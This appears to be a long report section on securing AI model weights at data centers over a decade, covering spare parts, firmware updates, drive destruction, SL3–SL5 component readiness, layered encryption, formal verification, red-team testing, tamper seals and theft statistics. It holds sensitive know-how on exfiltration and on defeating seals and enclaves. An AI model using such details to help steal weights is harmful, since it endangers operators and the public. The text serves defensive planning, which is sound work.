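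Lost capacity adds up, however. Suppose 2% of servers fail each month and a fifth of those failures are permanent, a fraction invented for illustration. After five years, 79% of the servers would still work. To have full capacity then, the operator would have to buy about 27% more hardware at the start, which would cost roughly $870 million at the 100-megawatt site. If every failure were permanent, fewer than half the servers would still work after three years. Pumps, power supplies and network switches also fail, and some of them serve so many machines that staff can't leave them broken.

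*Keeping spares inside.* At the same assumed rate, about 29 servers a month would need new parts or complete replacement. With deliveries every three months, the site would need about 86 spare servers a quarter on average, and a stock of 110 would be enough in 99% of quarters. Inspectors could examine all 110, whereas they could only sample the original delivery. *AIReSim* (2026) is a simulator that estimates how many spares a cluster needs at a given failure rate and recovery time.

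The 110 figure assumes that failures are independent. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that made solid-state drives stop accepting new data. A bug like that can affect many machines at once, and the spares too if they run the same firmware.

*Repair by escorted staff.* Vendor technicians know the equipment best, but they bring tools and parts from outside. Thiergart and colleagues require continuous escort and a log of everything the technicians do. Training the facility's custodians to swap whole servers avoids most of these visits. A custodian can then move the broken server to a workshop inside the protected zone, where a vendor technician can repair it without going near machines that hold weights.

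A robot can't be bribed, and it could replace standard parts such as drives or entire servers if the racks were designed for it. But it would add another computer to the protected zone, with its own firmware and maintenance needs, and someone who took it over could use it to remove a drive. The SL5 draft bans wireless connections and restricts cameras in protected zones, so a mobile robot would need a cable or rail and probably a special exemption.

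For most sites, the best arrangement seems to be to keep spares inside and have trained custodians swap them in. An inference facility can also leave broken servers in place until the next planned replacement, so staff enter the hall less often.

### Firmware over ten years

Each server contains firmware for its processors, drives, network cards, management controller and other parts. If ten kinds of components each get two updates a year, the site receives 200 updates in ten years. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one would be 87%. But refusing all updates would have left AMD servers open to StackWarp and Fabricked after those attacks became public. Attackers can also compare old and new firmware to learn what an update fixed.

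A signature on an update confirms who approved it, not that it is safe. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed a correctly signed update in which Russian intelligence had hidden a back door. A cautious operator could handle updates in this order:

1. Staff check the signature and decide whether the update repairs a flaw that someone could exploit inside this facility. If it doesn't, they can usually wait.
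2. They test the update on machines that have never held weights.
3. They install it on a few racks and watch for failures before updating the rest.
4. They add the new version to the key server's list of approved software and remove the old one. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the flawed version and still get the weights.

Testing an update before installing it protects against a bad update but leaves the known flaw open for longer. For a flaw that needs physical access or control of the host, a few weeks of testing seem reasonable. A flaw that outsiders can reach through prompts is more urgent, and shutting down the affected servers until the test is finished may be safer than running them unpatched or installing the update untested.

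After a vendor ends support, newly discovered flaws go unpatched. For critical components that operators can't safely buy, Thiergart and colleagues suggest custom development, with the source code, build instructions and tests kept so that maintenance can continue. An operator could try to negotiate similar rights for standard products. But source code isn't enough if the chip accepts only firmware that the vendor has signed, so the contract would also have to cover signing. Without such a contract, the operator should plan to replace the hardware before support ends, which means inspecting another large delivery.

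### Returns and destruction

Manufacturers often want failed parts back in exchange for a warranty replacement. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the chip may still contain its identity key, so staff should remove the chip from the key server's list before it leaves. A part that comes back from repair needs the same inspection as a new one.

Drives pose a greater risk because they keep data without power. The drives that Salpekar and colleagues describe could no longer accept new data, so they couldn't be erased by overwriting. Encryption protects a drive's contents as long as the key stays secret, but a technician may not know whether a fault left something unencrypted. The operator should therefore keep every failed drive and then destroy it.

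The site could also afford to keep failed accelerators. If each of the 29 permanent failures a month disables one GPU, the site loses about $19 million a year, or 0.6% of its hardware's price. Inspectors could then take apart about 350 broken chips a year without destroying working ones. These chips aren't a random sample, though, because an attacker will try to build a Trojan that doesn't make the chip fail.

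Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no section on destroying media. The NSA requires operators of classified systems to grind solid-state drives into particles about two millimeters across. Modern flash memory can store more than 10 gigabits per square millimeter, so one such particle could still hold around 5 gigabytes, although reading it would take an exceptional laboratory. If operators encrypt everything from the start and then grind the drives on site, an attacker would have to defeat both measures.

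Two people should watch the destruction and check each serial number against the inventory, because a drive that was recorded as shredded but wasn't could still contain the whole model. Rising prices may also tempt operators to sell old accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported that prices in China for five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers had tripled. An operator that sells its retired machines should first remove the drives and every other part that stores data without power, and destroy any part it can't reliably erase.

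## Off-the-shelf or purpose-built components

An operator can buy nearly everything it needs for SL3 off the shelf. For SL5, it can buy locks, data diodes and encryptors, but no current accelerator meets the SL5 draft's requirements. RAND and the SL5 Task Force disagree on whether an operator has to wait for one that does.

### SL3 and SL4

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls for protecting weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND's researchers adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53 to counter 31 highly feasible attack vectors. They expect that a company can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

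That schedule leaves no time for new hardware, since an accelerator takes years to develop. It also means introducing five to ten controls a week, so a company may well spend more on staff time than on equipment. Some of the work may already be done. When RAND drew up similar levels for protecting research methods, it found that the lower levels closely match practices most leading developers might already follow.

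The hardware for running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is available almost ready-made. NVIDIA publishes a design that combines a CPU's TEE, confidential GPUs and a stripped-down operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, current Blackwell servers extend the protection across up to eight GPUs. Eight GPUs with 183 gigabytes each hold 1.46 terabytes, slightly too little for Kimi K3's weights, so the largest models need GPUs with more memory or the newer Rubin racks.

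These products have a serious gap even at SL3. The $159 board used in the DDRop attack is well within the million-dollar budget of an SL3 attacker, and a technician who could install it is the kind of insider that SL3 protections should stop. An operator can use an ordinary CPU's TEE at SL3 only if nobody can open a server unobserved.

Off-the-shelf components first fall short of a formal requirement at SL4. RAND's 2024 conditions for that level require a TEE that withstands physical attacks, and Intel and AMD both say they don't guarantee this for their products. An alarmed enclosure around the servers can partly compensate.

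### Whether anyone can build SL5 today

RAND's proposed secure inference data center would be an SL5 facility for running finished models. RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts. Data diodes make connections one-way, and the parts exchange data under mathematically checked rules. RAND works from the overall concept down to the circuits, leaves out every feature the job doesn't need, and reserves mathematical proof for the components that need the most assurance.

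RAND concludes that operators can build such a facility today from proven technologies, but they can't buy one ready-made. Diodes have been on sale for decades, and operators could probably buy the servers and accelerators too. They would have to develop the separation between the parts, the rules for exchanging data and the minimal software. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now, and using the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

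Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029, with preparations starting now because buildings, hardware and organizational changes take years. They also find that current accelerators lack features SL5 needs. They designed their draft mainly for an AI company that is close to automating its own research, which is far more demanding to protect than a facility serving one model. An inference facility that changed its software once a month would have to test and sign 12 programs a year, while a research laboratory that ran 100 new experiments a day would have to test and sign 36,500. The laboratory also has to protect its methods, not only its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some measures for protecting methods might need government support and years of preparation.

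The different jobs explain most of the gap between the two positions, but not all of it. The SL5 draft also covers inference, and Thiergart and colleagues require the same accelerator features for it. They assume an attacker may control the host. Gaining that control would be much harder in RAND's facility, where nobody can change the software and few people can approach the machines. But an attacker who altered the servers before delivery would already have control.

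RAND's optimism seems justified for the weights, because diodes and a tight cap on outbound data limit what even a malicious server can send. It is less convincing for keys and prompts, which are small enough to leak despite both.

An operator might also modify accelerators already on the market. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares options that range from software changes to custom hardware. The two main components are a secure enclosure and an added processor that enforces agreed rules. Choosing between designs is largely a trade-off between security and how soon they could be deployed. For a facility that needs protection before 2029, an enclosure around existing chips is probably the more realistic option.

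### How the NSA layers ordinary products

Governments have faced the same choice with classified networks. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program is based on the principle that layers of properly configured commercial products can adequately protect classified data. The program is meant to let agencies field a system in months instead of years.

An agency chooses independently tested products from an approved list and combines them according to an NSA blueprint called a capability package. In the blueprint for connecting two sites, a device at each end encrypts the data, and a second device encrypts the result again. An eavesdropper has to break the outer encryption before reaching the inner layer. This use of two layers is the NSA's Rule of Two, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt for links between a company's facilities.

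The NSA says its blueprint for stored data covers information up to top secret. That is good evidence that layered commercial products can protect data from foreign states, because the agency is unlikely to risk its own secrets on a design it doesn't trust. But according to NSA's *Capability Packages*, each blueprint comes with a classified risk assessment, so a private AI company can copy the published design without learning how much risk the NSA decided to accept.

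The program protects data in transit and in storage, but its protection for stored data applies only when the device is off or nobody has logged in. A server that answers prompts all day stays on and logged in, so its stored data is not covered. An operator can encrypt the weights with two ciphers, but the accelerator has to remove both layers before it can compute, so the Rule of Two does not protect the accelerator, which is the component that most needs protection.

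### When both layers fail together

Two layers are much better than one only if they have different flaws. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than unrelated mistakes would explain. Some problems are hard enough that different people make similar mistakes on them.

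Reliability engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that affect every layer at once. If each of two layers fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². The table assumes a 10% chance that an attacker finds a usable flaw in any one product over ten years.

| Share of flaws common to all layers | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
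| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

If 10% of flaws are shared, adding layers cannot bring the risk below 1%. Even the eight independent layers that RAND calls for at SL5 would leave it at 1%. Better products don't remove the problem either. If the chance of a flaw in each product falls to 1%, two fully independent layers fail together 0.01% of the time, but two layers with 10% shared flaws fail together 11 times as often.

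Products from different brands can share a flaw when they use the same supplier's code. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in code that the chipmaker Infineon supplied for generating RSA keys. The code had passed security certification and was used in products from many companies, including some 760,000 Estonian identity cards. Pairing two of those products from different brands would not have protected an operator against the flaw.

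The NSA originally required its customers to buy the two layers from separate vendors. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the agency now also accepts both from one manufacturer that can prove the products' code and cryptography are sufficiently independent. This is reasonable for code, since two separate codebases from one company may well be more diverse than two brands' products that share a library. But a single manufacturer has one set of employees to bribe and answers to one government. For SL5, it makes sense to require different manufacturers and also check what their products have in common.

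The NSA's March 2026 blueprint for stored data adds a design with two layers of disk encryption, both in software. Both layers depend on the same processor, so the design would do little against an attacker who has planted something in the chip.

Using different manufacturers for the two tunnels doesn't protect against a failure in the underlying mathematics. Products in the NSA program use algorithms from one approved suite, so a flaw in a shared method would open both tunnels at once. Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 announcement of flaws in widely used cryptography makes this more than a theoretical worry. The NSA's rules offer a good remedy in symmetric keys that staff deliver in advance. If one tunnel uses these keys and the other uses post-quantum methods, an attacker who defeats all public-key cryptography still has to get through the first. This would cost an AI company little,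 because it already needs couriers for its drives.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always does what its specification requires. Gekker and colleagues ranked it ninth in importance in their survey of AI security priorities.

Suppose a filter must block any outgoing message longer than 1,024 bytes, including an 8-byte header. The program adds 8 to the message length and compares the total with 1,024. If it stores the total in 16 bits, the count returns to zero after 65,535, so a message of 65,530 bytes appears to have a total length of 2 and passes. Only eight of the 65,536 possible lengths trigger the error, so a thousand tests with random lengths would have about an 11% chance of finding it. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail for those eight lengths and reveal the mistake.

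The proof shows only that the filter meets its specification. If the specification limits the length of each message but not how many may leave, a thief could send Kimi K3's weights out through a verified filter in about 1.5 billion short messages.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what memory each program can use. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing the tools. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof exposed another 144.

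The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, the compiler and 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors, but the assumption about the hardware remains. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a processor flaw that let programs read memory that a kernel had denied them. A proof about the kernel's code could not have ruled out this flaw, and it cannot stop a technician from physically probing the hardware.

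Defense One (2025) describes a program at DARPA, the US military research agency, in which expert teams failed to break into a quadcopter with formally verified flight software. In the same program, attackers were given control of one part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4, and they could not break out of it in six weeks. Most of the helicopter's software was unverified, but a small verified core kept the parts isolated from one another, which is roughly what RAND wants in a data center. Defense One's commentary goes too far in treating the quadcopter result as evidence that complete confidence in software is possible, because the attackers had only weeks and a top state agency could spend years on an attack.

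Proving the roughly 40 million lines of Linux correct would take more than 90,000 person-years at seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year. AI is quickly reducing the work involved. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that an AI tool had verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify the handshake in WireGuard, the encryption software built into Linux. The handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, is about 1,200 lines of code and would take nearly three person-years to verify at seL4's rate.

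AI helps less with deciding what to prove. Klein and June Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write the specifications may feel safer than they are, according to Inc. Russia. Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells software testing, said Antithesis had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point fits the 16-bit example, where the result depends on what someone remembered to specify.

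A verified program must also be verified again after every change, which slows updates. Apple updates its verified cryptographic library cautiously for this reason. The delay is a nuisance for a research laboratory but hardly matters in a facility with fixed software.

*Software that runs models.* *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026) says that a RAND study in June 2026 examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. They probably can't secure all of it for several years, partly because operators can't prove anything about firmware whose code the vendor keeps secret. They look feasible now for a key server, an outbound filter or the rules for exchanging data between separated parts.

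The programs that serve models to users badly need security scrutiny. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers sent many overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used serving programs. They found 16 vulnerabilities, ten of which the developers have confirmed. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. A trusted execution environment would not have prevented this, because both prompts were inside the same program. A facility that serves one model could use a much smaller program that handles each user separately, though it would lose some of the speed that comes from processing requests together.

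An operator can also prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. Generating an answer with its proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, so proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the load. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published theory, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. A proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes and would take an hour and 40 minutes to send through a 25-kilobit-per-second cap, so staff would have to check the proofs inside the facility.

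### A verdict for each component

Some products that look finished still need work by the operator. In September 2026, OPAQUE released a standard for software that gives a model's decryption key only to approved hardware. All 91 checks in its public test suite use simulated evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE ran the key-release process separately on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but an operator would have to repeat that on its own machines. The standard also does not solve the problem of attestation keys stolen from a chip.

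In the table, "buy" means a suitable product exists, "adapt" means ordinary products need a special arrangement, "build" means someone has to develop the component, and "wait" means only a chipmaker can supply it. These ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested a complete SL5 facility.

| Component | SL3 | SL5, fixed model | SL5, live research |
|---|---|---|---|
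| Walls, locks and alarms | Buy | Buy, to SCIF rules | Buy, to SCIF rules |
| Radio shielding | Not essential | Adapt to AI racks' cooling and cables | Same |
| Data diodes | Optional | Buy | Buy |
| Outbound cap | Buy; ordinary network equipment can limit rates | Build a simple device that can't exceed the cap | Same, but training across sites won't fit through it |
| Link encryptors | Buy | Buy two with different code, chips and mathematics | Same for slow links; fast links remain unsettled |
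| Hardware security module (HSM) | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Key server | Buy | Build small and verify | Same, with far more programs to approve |
| CPU's TEE | Buy, and guard the servers | Adapt, inside a tamper-sensing rack | Wait |
| Accelerator | Buy | Adapt, inside the same rack | Wait |
| Software that serves the model | Buy, and patch quickly | Build small and verify | Adapt; too changeable to verify fully |
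| Tamper-sensing rack | Not essential | Build | Build |

The buildings are cheap compared with the chips. At $350 to $1,000 per square foot, a secure hall of 50,000 square feet would cost $17.5 million to $50 million. MIRI's shielding for the 100-megawatt site would add $3.5 million to $15 million. The total is at most about 2% of the $3.2 billion cost of the site's computing hardware.

A new accelerator would be expensive to design. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing an advanced chip for a 5-nanometer manufacturing process costs about $540 million, a sixth of the price of the site's hardware, and designs for newer processes cost more. Adding security features to a chip that a manufacturer is already developing should be far cheaper. If six sites of this size shared the cost of a new design, each would pay $90 million, about as much as it would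 lose from a 3% drop in throughput. Several large operators together could therefore afford a purpose-built accelerator, but they would have to wait years for it.

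## What tests and inspections can show about years of protection

An operator needs some reason to trust its components before ten years have passed, whether it buys them or builds them. It can collect certificates, hire people to attack the facility, check seals and count the years without a known theft. Most of this evidence covers a single day or a few months, and much of it would look the same if a state agency had already copied the weights.

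### Certificates

A certificate shows that an auditor compared a facility with a list of requirements and found no serious gap. An ISO 27001 certificate, common in information security, lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A site that installs 20 firmware updates a year would install 60 in that time, and any of them could weaken a protection the auditor had checked.

The requirements themselves also have gaps. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, with the needs of a data center that trains leading models for a single owner. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls are still essential. The standards assume that the traffic worth inspecting crosses the data center's boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators,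 over links with nowhere to place an inspection device.

The standards also don't define model weights as critical data, and they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that let training restart after a failure. A company could pass an audit and still keep a complete model on a poorly guarded drive. The Foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing catalogs, as the SL5 draft does.

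NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, was open for comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to a separate initiative. Even full compliance would therefore show nothing about an operator's guards or the people who carry its drives. Others are working on the missing parts. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held that July, speakers presented RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 overlay and a version of the SCIF rules for AI data centers.

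An auditor can't do much with the SL5 draft yet. The version by Thiergart and colleagues adds to ten of NIST's control families, but not to the assessment family, which includes penetration testing. Gekker and colleagues say that organizations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance even with published standards, and that companies may improve whatever auditors measure instead of their defenses. They want researchers to study whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Until someone does those studies, a certificate is mainly good evidence that a company hasn't neglected its security.

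### Why a failed attack proves so little

In a penetration test, hired specialists look for ways into a system. A red team pursues a goal, such as stealing the weights, by any method its client permits. If the team succeeds, the operator knows that a way in exists, but a failure is much harder to interpret.

Suppose each person-year of effort has the same independent chance of finding a way to the weights. Six experts working for two months put in one person-year. An OC5 operation with 1,000 experts over three years puts in 3,000. If the chance is 0.1% per person-year, the six experts fail 99.9% of the time, while the OC5 operation succeeds 95% of the time. Red teams would have to fail for more than 80,000 person-years to show by testing alone that the OC5 operation's chance was below 10%.

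The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, because a thousand experts would duplicate much of each other's work. But a state also knows of unpublished software flaws, has intercepted messages, and may have corrupted a supplier years ago. A hired team can't bring any of these. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, so they had little commercial reason to say this.

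They propose giving the red team what a state could obtain: an insider's password, a foothold in the network, physical access and the internal documentation. The test then starts as if the outer layers had already failed. If a team with full control of a server in the weight enclave can't push data out faster than the outbound cap, the result holds however an attacker gains that control. It also stays valid longer than most test results, because it depends on one simple device that rarely changes.

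Gekker and colleagues also want the contract to state how many person-years of expert work the client is buying, and to allow malware, deception of staff and physical intrusion. Otherwise a company can forbid the attacks most likely to work and still claim that it passed. Some exercises should be run without telling the security team, to test whether anyone notices the attack. The contract should set deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent flaws, and require a retest afterwards.

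In 2005, Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tested security devices and programs. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, calls an assessment worthless if it finds no vulnerabilities. That rule seems right for a whole facility, which always has flaws, but too strict for a single data diode. Johnston also found that sponsors rarely pay for rigorous tests of attacks and countermeasures, partly because such tests make it painfully clear to managers that the vulnerabilities are real.

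### Mock armed attacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock assault on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Attackers and guards use laser equipment instead of live weapons, and the attackers try to reach machinery whose destruction could damage the reactor. An AI facility could run the same kind of test with the server hall as the target.

Such an exercise tests assumptions behind a calculation like EASI, such as that the guards can stop intruders once they arrive. But holding one every three years produces very few results. If the guards win three out of three, their chance of losing the next comparable fight could still be as high as 63%, because guards with that chance of losing would win three in a row 5% of the time. Simple timed drills are much cheaper. One a month gives 120 response times in ten years, which is enough to show whether the response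 time has risen from four minutes to six.

Plant staff know roughly when a mock assault is coming, partly so that guards with live ammunition don't mistake it for a real one. Guards who have prepared for weeks probably respond faster than they would on an ordinary night. The test result also applies only to attackers about as strong as the mock ones, and only until the guard force or layout changes.

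### Seals

A seal is meant to show that somebody has opened a container, not to keep them out. An AI operator might put seals on drives in transit, on bags that hold HSMs or on racks between repairs. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reports that a Los Alamos team, after years of testing seals, had defeated all 94 designs it had studied by then. The attacks took between three seconds and 125 minutes.

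*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team had developed 393 attacks on 244 seal designs and defeated every design. Defeating a seal meant opening it and then resealing or replacing it so that the usual inspection found nothing wrong. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each design, carried out by one well-practiced person.

| | Median | Mean |
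|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to think of the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

More expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed. About 19% of the designs had a role in nuclear safeguards (Johnston, 2006, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

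The evidence behind these figures is weaker than the table suggests. The team proved only 7% of the attacks in blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 34%, it had no user to test against and relied on its own judgment. The seals are also at least 20 years old. Still, a separate blind test suggests inspectors do badly. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a test in which 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages, some of which a college student had tampered with by simple methods. The experts did no better than random guessing.

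The evidence from a seal that looks intact therefore depends on how well the inspector can detect tampering. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone opened a case of drives in transit. If inspectors notice half of such openings, a seal that looks intact to them lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they are guessing, the chance stays at 1%.

Training with samples of attacked seals helps inspectors detect tampering. Johnston also found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) noted in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never made such changes.

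An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, and an attacker can repair the damage or fit a counterfeit before then. A better design, which Johnston calls an "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret from the day it is installed and erases it when anyone opens the container. Repairing the damage no longer helps the attacker, who would need to know the secret to forge an untouched seal. Los Alamos built about two dozen prototypes, but Johnston and Warner list battery life, false alarms and ways of sneaking past the sensors as unsolved problems.

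### Continuous signals

Johnston and Warner apply the same idea to alarms. An intruder can silence an ordinary alarm by cutting the line. If the site instead sends a short "all OK" code at intervals, and only the owner knows the next correct value, cutting the line stops the codes, and a missing code counts as an alarm.

Continuous attestation, in which each chip repeatedly signs a report of the software it is running, works in much the same way. If the 57,600 GPUs at the 100-megawatt site reported every hour, the operator would collect about five billion reports in ten years. One design flaw or stolen signing key could let an attacker forge many of them, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Many reports also describe only the software loaded at startup, so they can fail to reveal later changes an attacker makes to a running program.

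Attestation is probably most useful for catching ordinary mistakes, such as a server that still runs last year's firmware. It can reveal these within an hour, whereas a yearly audit might miss them for months. Gekker and colleagues suggest combining continuous checks with outside audits, which can look for things that chips don't report.

### Watching the entrances together

Arms control provides a precedent for inspections lasting more than ten years. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to a plant in Utah. For 13 years, both teams watched the gates and could examine any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile.

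*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes something similar for AI chips. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats cameras and inspections as less robust supplements to other methods, and notes that many of those methods still need to be built or stress-tested.

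A drive holding a stolen model fits in a pocket, so it is harder for inspectors to spot than a missile or a rack of chips. If 200 people each leave the protected zone twice a day, 250 days a year, the guards see about a million exits in ten years. If the guards search everyone and miss 1% of hidden drives, each attempt to smuggle one out has a 1% chance of success, which rises to about 95% if they search only one person in 20. The operator should therefore search everyone, and also regularly count the drives inside the zone to catch thefts that the searches missed.

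To guard against theft, a facility's owner and a second organization, such as the landlord or a government agency, can each keep their own cameras and records, so that a bribed guard can't erase the only recording. They can work together, unlike in arms control, where the inspectors distrust the owner of the plant. Gekker and colleagues point to US nuclear plants, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at each reactor site. However, inspectors give a spy agency more people to recruit. They add less risk if they stay at the entrances and never enter the server hall, but from there they can't see what data leaves by cable.

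### What a record without thefts proves

How much an operator's record of no thefts proves depends on how many facility-years it covers. If the chance of a theft is p in each facility-year, and the years are independent, the chance of n facility-years without a theft is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a facility has no known thefts in 20 facility-years, the upper bound on the theft rate is 3/20, or 15% a year. If the true rate were higher, 20 facility-years would pass without a known theft less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 20 facility-years are too few to show that. If the operator would notice only half of all thefts, the bound doubles to 30%.

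| Upper bound per year | Facility-years needed if operators notice every theft | If they notice half | Risk over ten years at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 40 | 80% |
| 5% | 60 | 120 | 40% |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1% |

Supporting a bound of 1% a year on the chance of theft at a facility takes about 300 facility-years of records, such as 30 facilities operating for ten years each. Even within that bound, a given facility could have a 10% chance of a theft over a decade. Companies would have to pool their records to reach that total, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that companies lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft.

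Thefts can go undiscovered for months, so recent years without a known theft provide very little evidence of protection. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first upload. Suppose ten facilities have each run for two years without a known theft, for a total of 20 facility-years. If a theft takes 19 months to discover, only the first five months at each facility count, or about four facility-years in all. The upper bound on the annual chance of theft at a facility then rises from about 15% to about 50%.

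The calculation also assumes that theft occurs at a steady rate, like machine failure. But thieves choose when to attack, and they have more reason to attack as the models become more valuable. Suppose there was one serious attempt every ten facility-years in the past. The 20 facility-years would then include about two attempts. Even if both failed, the success rate per attempt could be as high as 78%. If the models later attract one serious attempt a year, the yearly risk of theft could also be as high as 78%, even though nothing in the facility has changed.

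The facilities are also not independent, because a flaw in a chip or encryption method that they all use exposes all of them at once. An attacker who finds such a flaw may wait to use it until the most valuable model arrives, and the record will show no breaches from it until then.

### Measuring what the defenders miss

An operator can estimate what share of thefts it notices by staging some and counting how many its staff catch, rather than guessing that it notices half. A tester might try to carry out a drive, copy a large file of random numbers at night, or ask a technician to skip a check. If the staff catch 10 out of 20, the true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%. If they catch all 20, the rate is probably at least 86% for thefts of that kind, and the 30% bound from 20 clean facility-years falls to about 17%.

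A test's result applies only to the kind of theft staged, and testers can stage only thefts they can think of. The tests also create a new risk, because a real thief who gets caught can claim to be a tester. Guards therefore need a way to check this claim, such as a sealed list of current tests held by two senior people, and should detain the person until they have checked.

Decoy data can reveal a theft that nobody noticed at the time. The operator can store a key that no legitimate program ever uses, so any attempt to use it triggers an alarm that is very rarely false. The operator can also mix invented conversations into the logs, with email addresses that appear nowhere else. If 1% of the stored conversations are decoys, a thief who copies 300 at random has about a 95% chance of taking at least one. A message to one of those addresses would be strong evidence of a leak. If no messages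 arrive, that is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because a spy agency may read the conversations for years without contacting anyone.

Repeated attacks by independent teams can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so if it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. For security flaws the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, and the flaw that a state would use may be one that neither team could find.

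Using a new team for each test also helps more than bringing the same team back. If each team has an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five teams will find it. One team that returns five times with the same methods may never have much more than a 30% chance.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and lists every assumption along the way. Take the claim that nobody can send the weights out over the network within ten years. It depends on at least three smaller claims:

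- Every cable out of the enclave passes through the outbound cap. Inspectors can trace the cables.
- The cap's hardware can't send data faster than its limit. A red team that controls the sending server can test this.
- The limit is low enough that even a compressed copy would take more than ten years. This rests on published research about compression.

The third claim could become false without any change to the facility if someone found a much better way to compress the weights. An earlier penetration test could not have revealed that risk. An assurance case at least records which claim depends on compression research, so someone knows to review the argument when a new result appears.

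The structure also shows how doubts add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the whole case is only about 77% likely to hold. For the whole case to be 95% likely, each claim would have to be about 99% likely.

Writing a good case is hard. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how RAND tried a related method, STPA, for an AI data center that faces a state attacker. STPA is a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts list the losses to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and work out how each control action could cause a loss. Comer and Young found they needed subject experts to refine the results accurately, and a facilitator whenever they departed far from the standard process.

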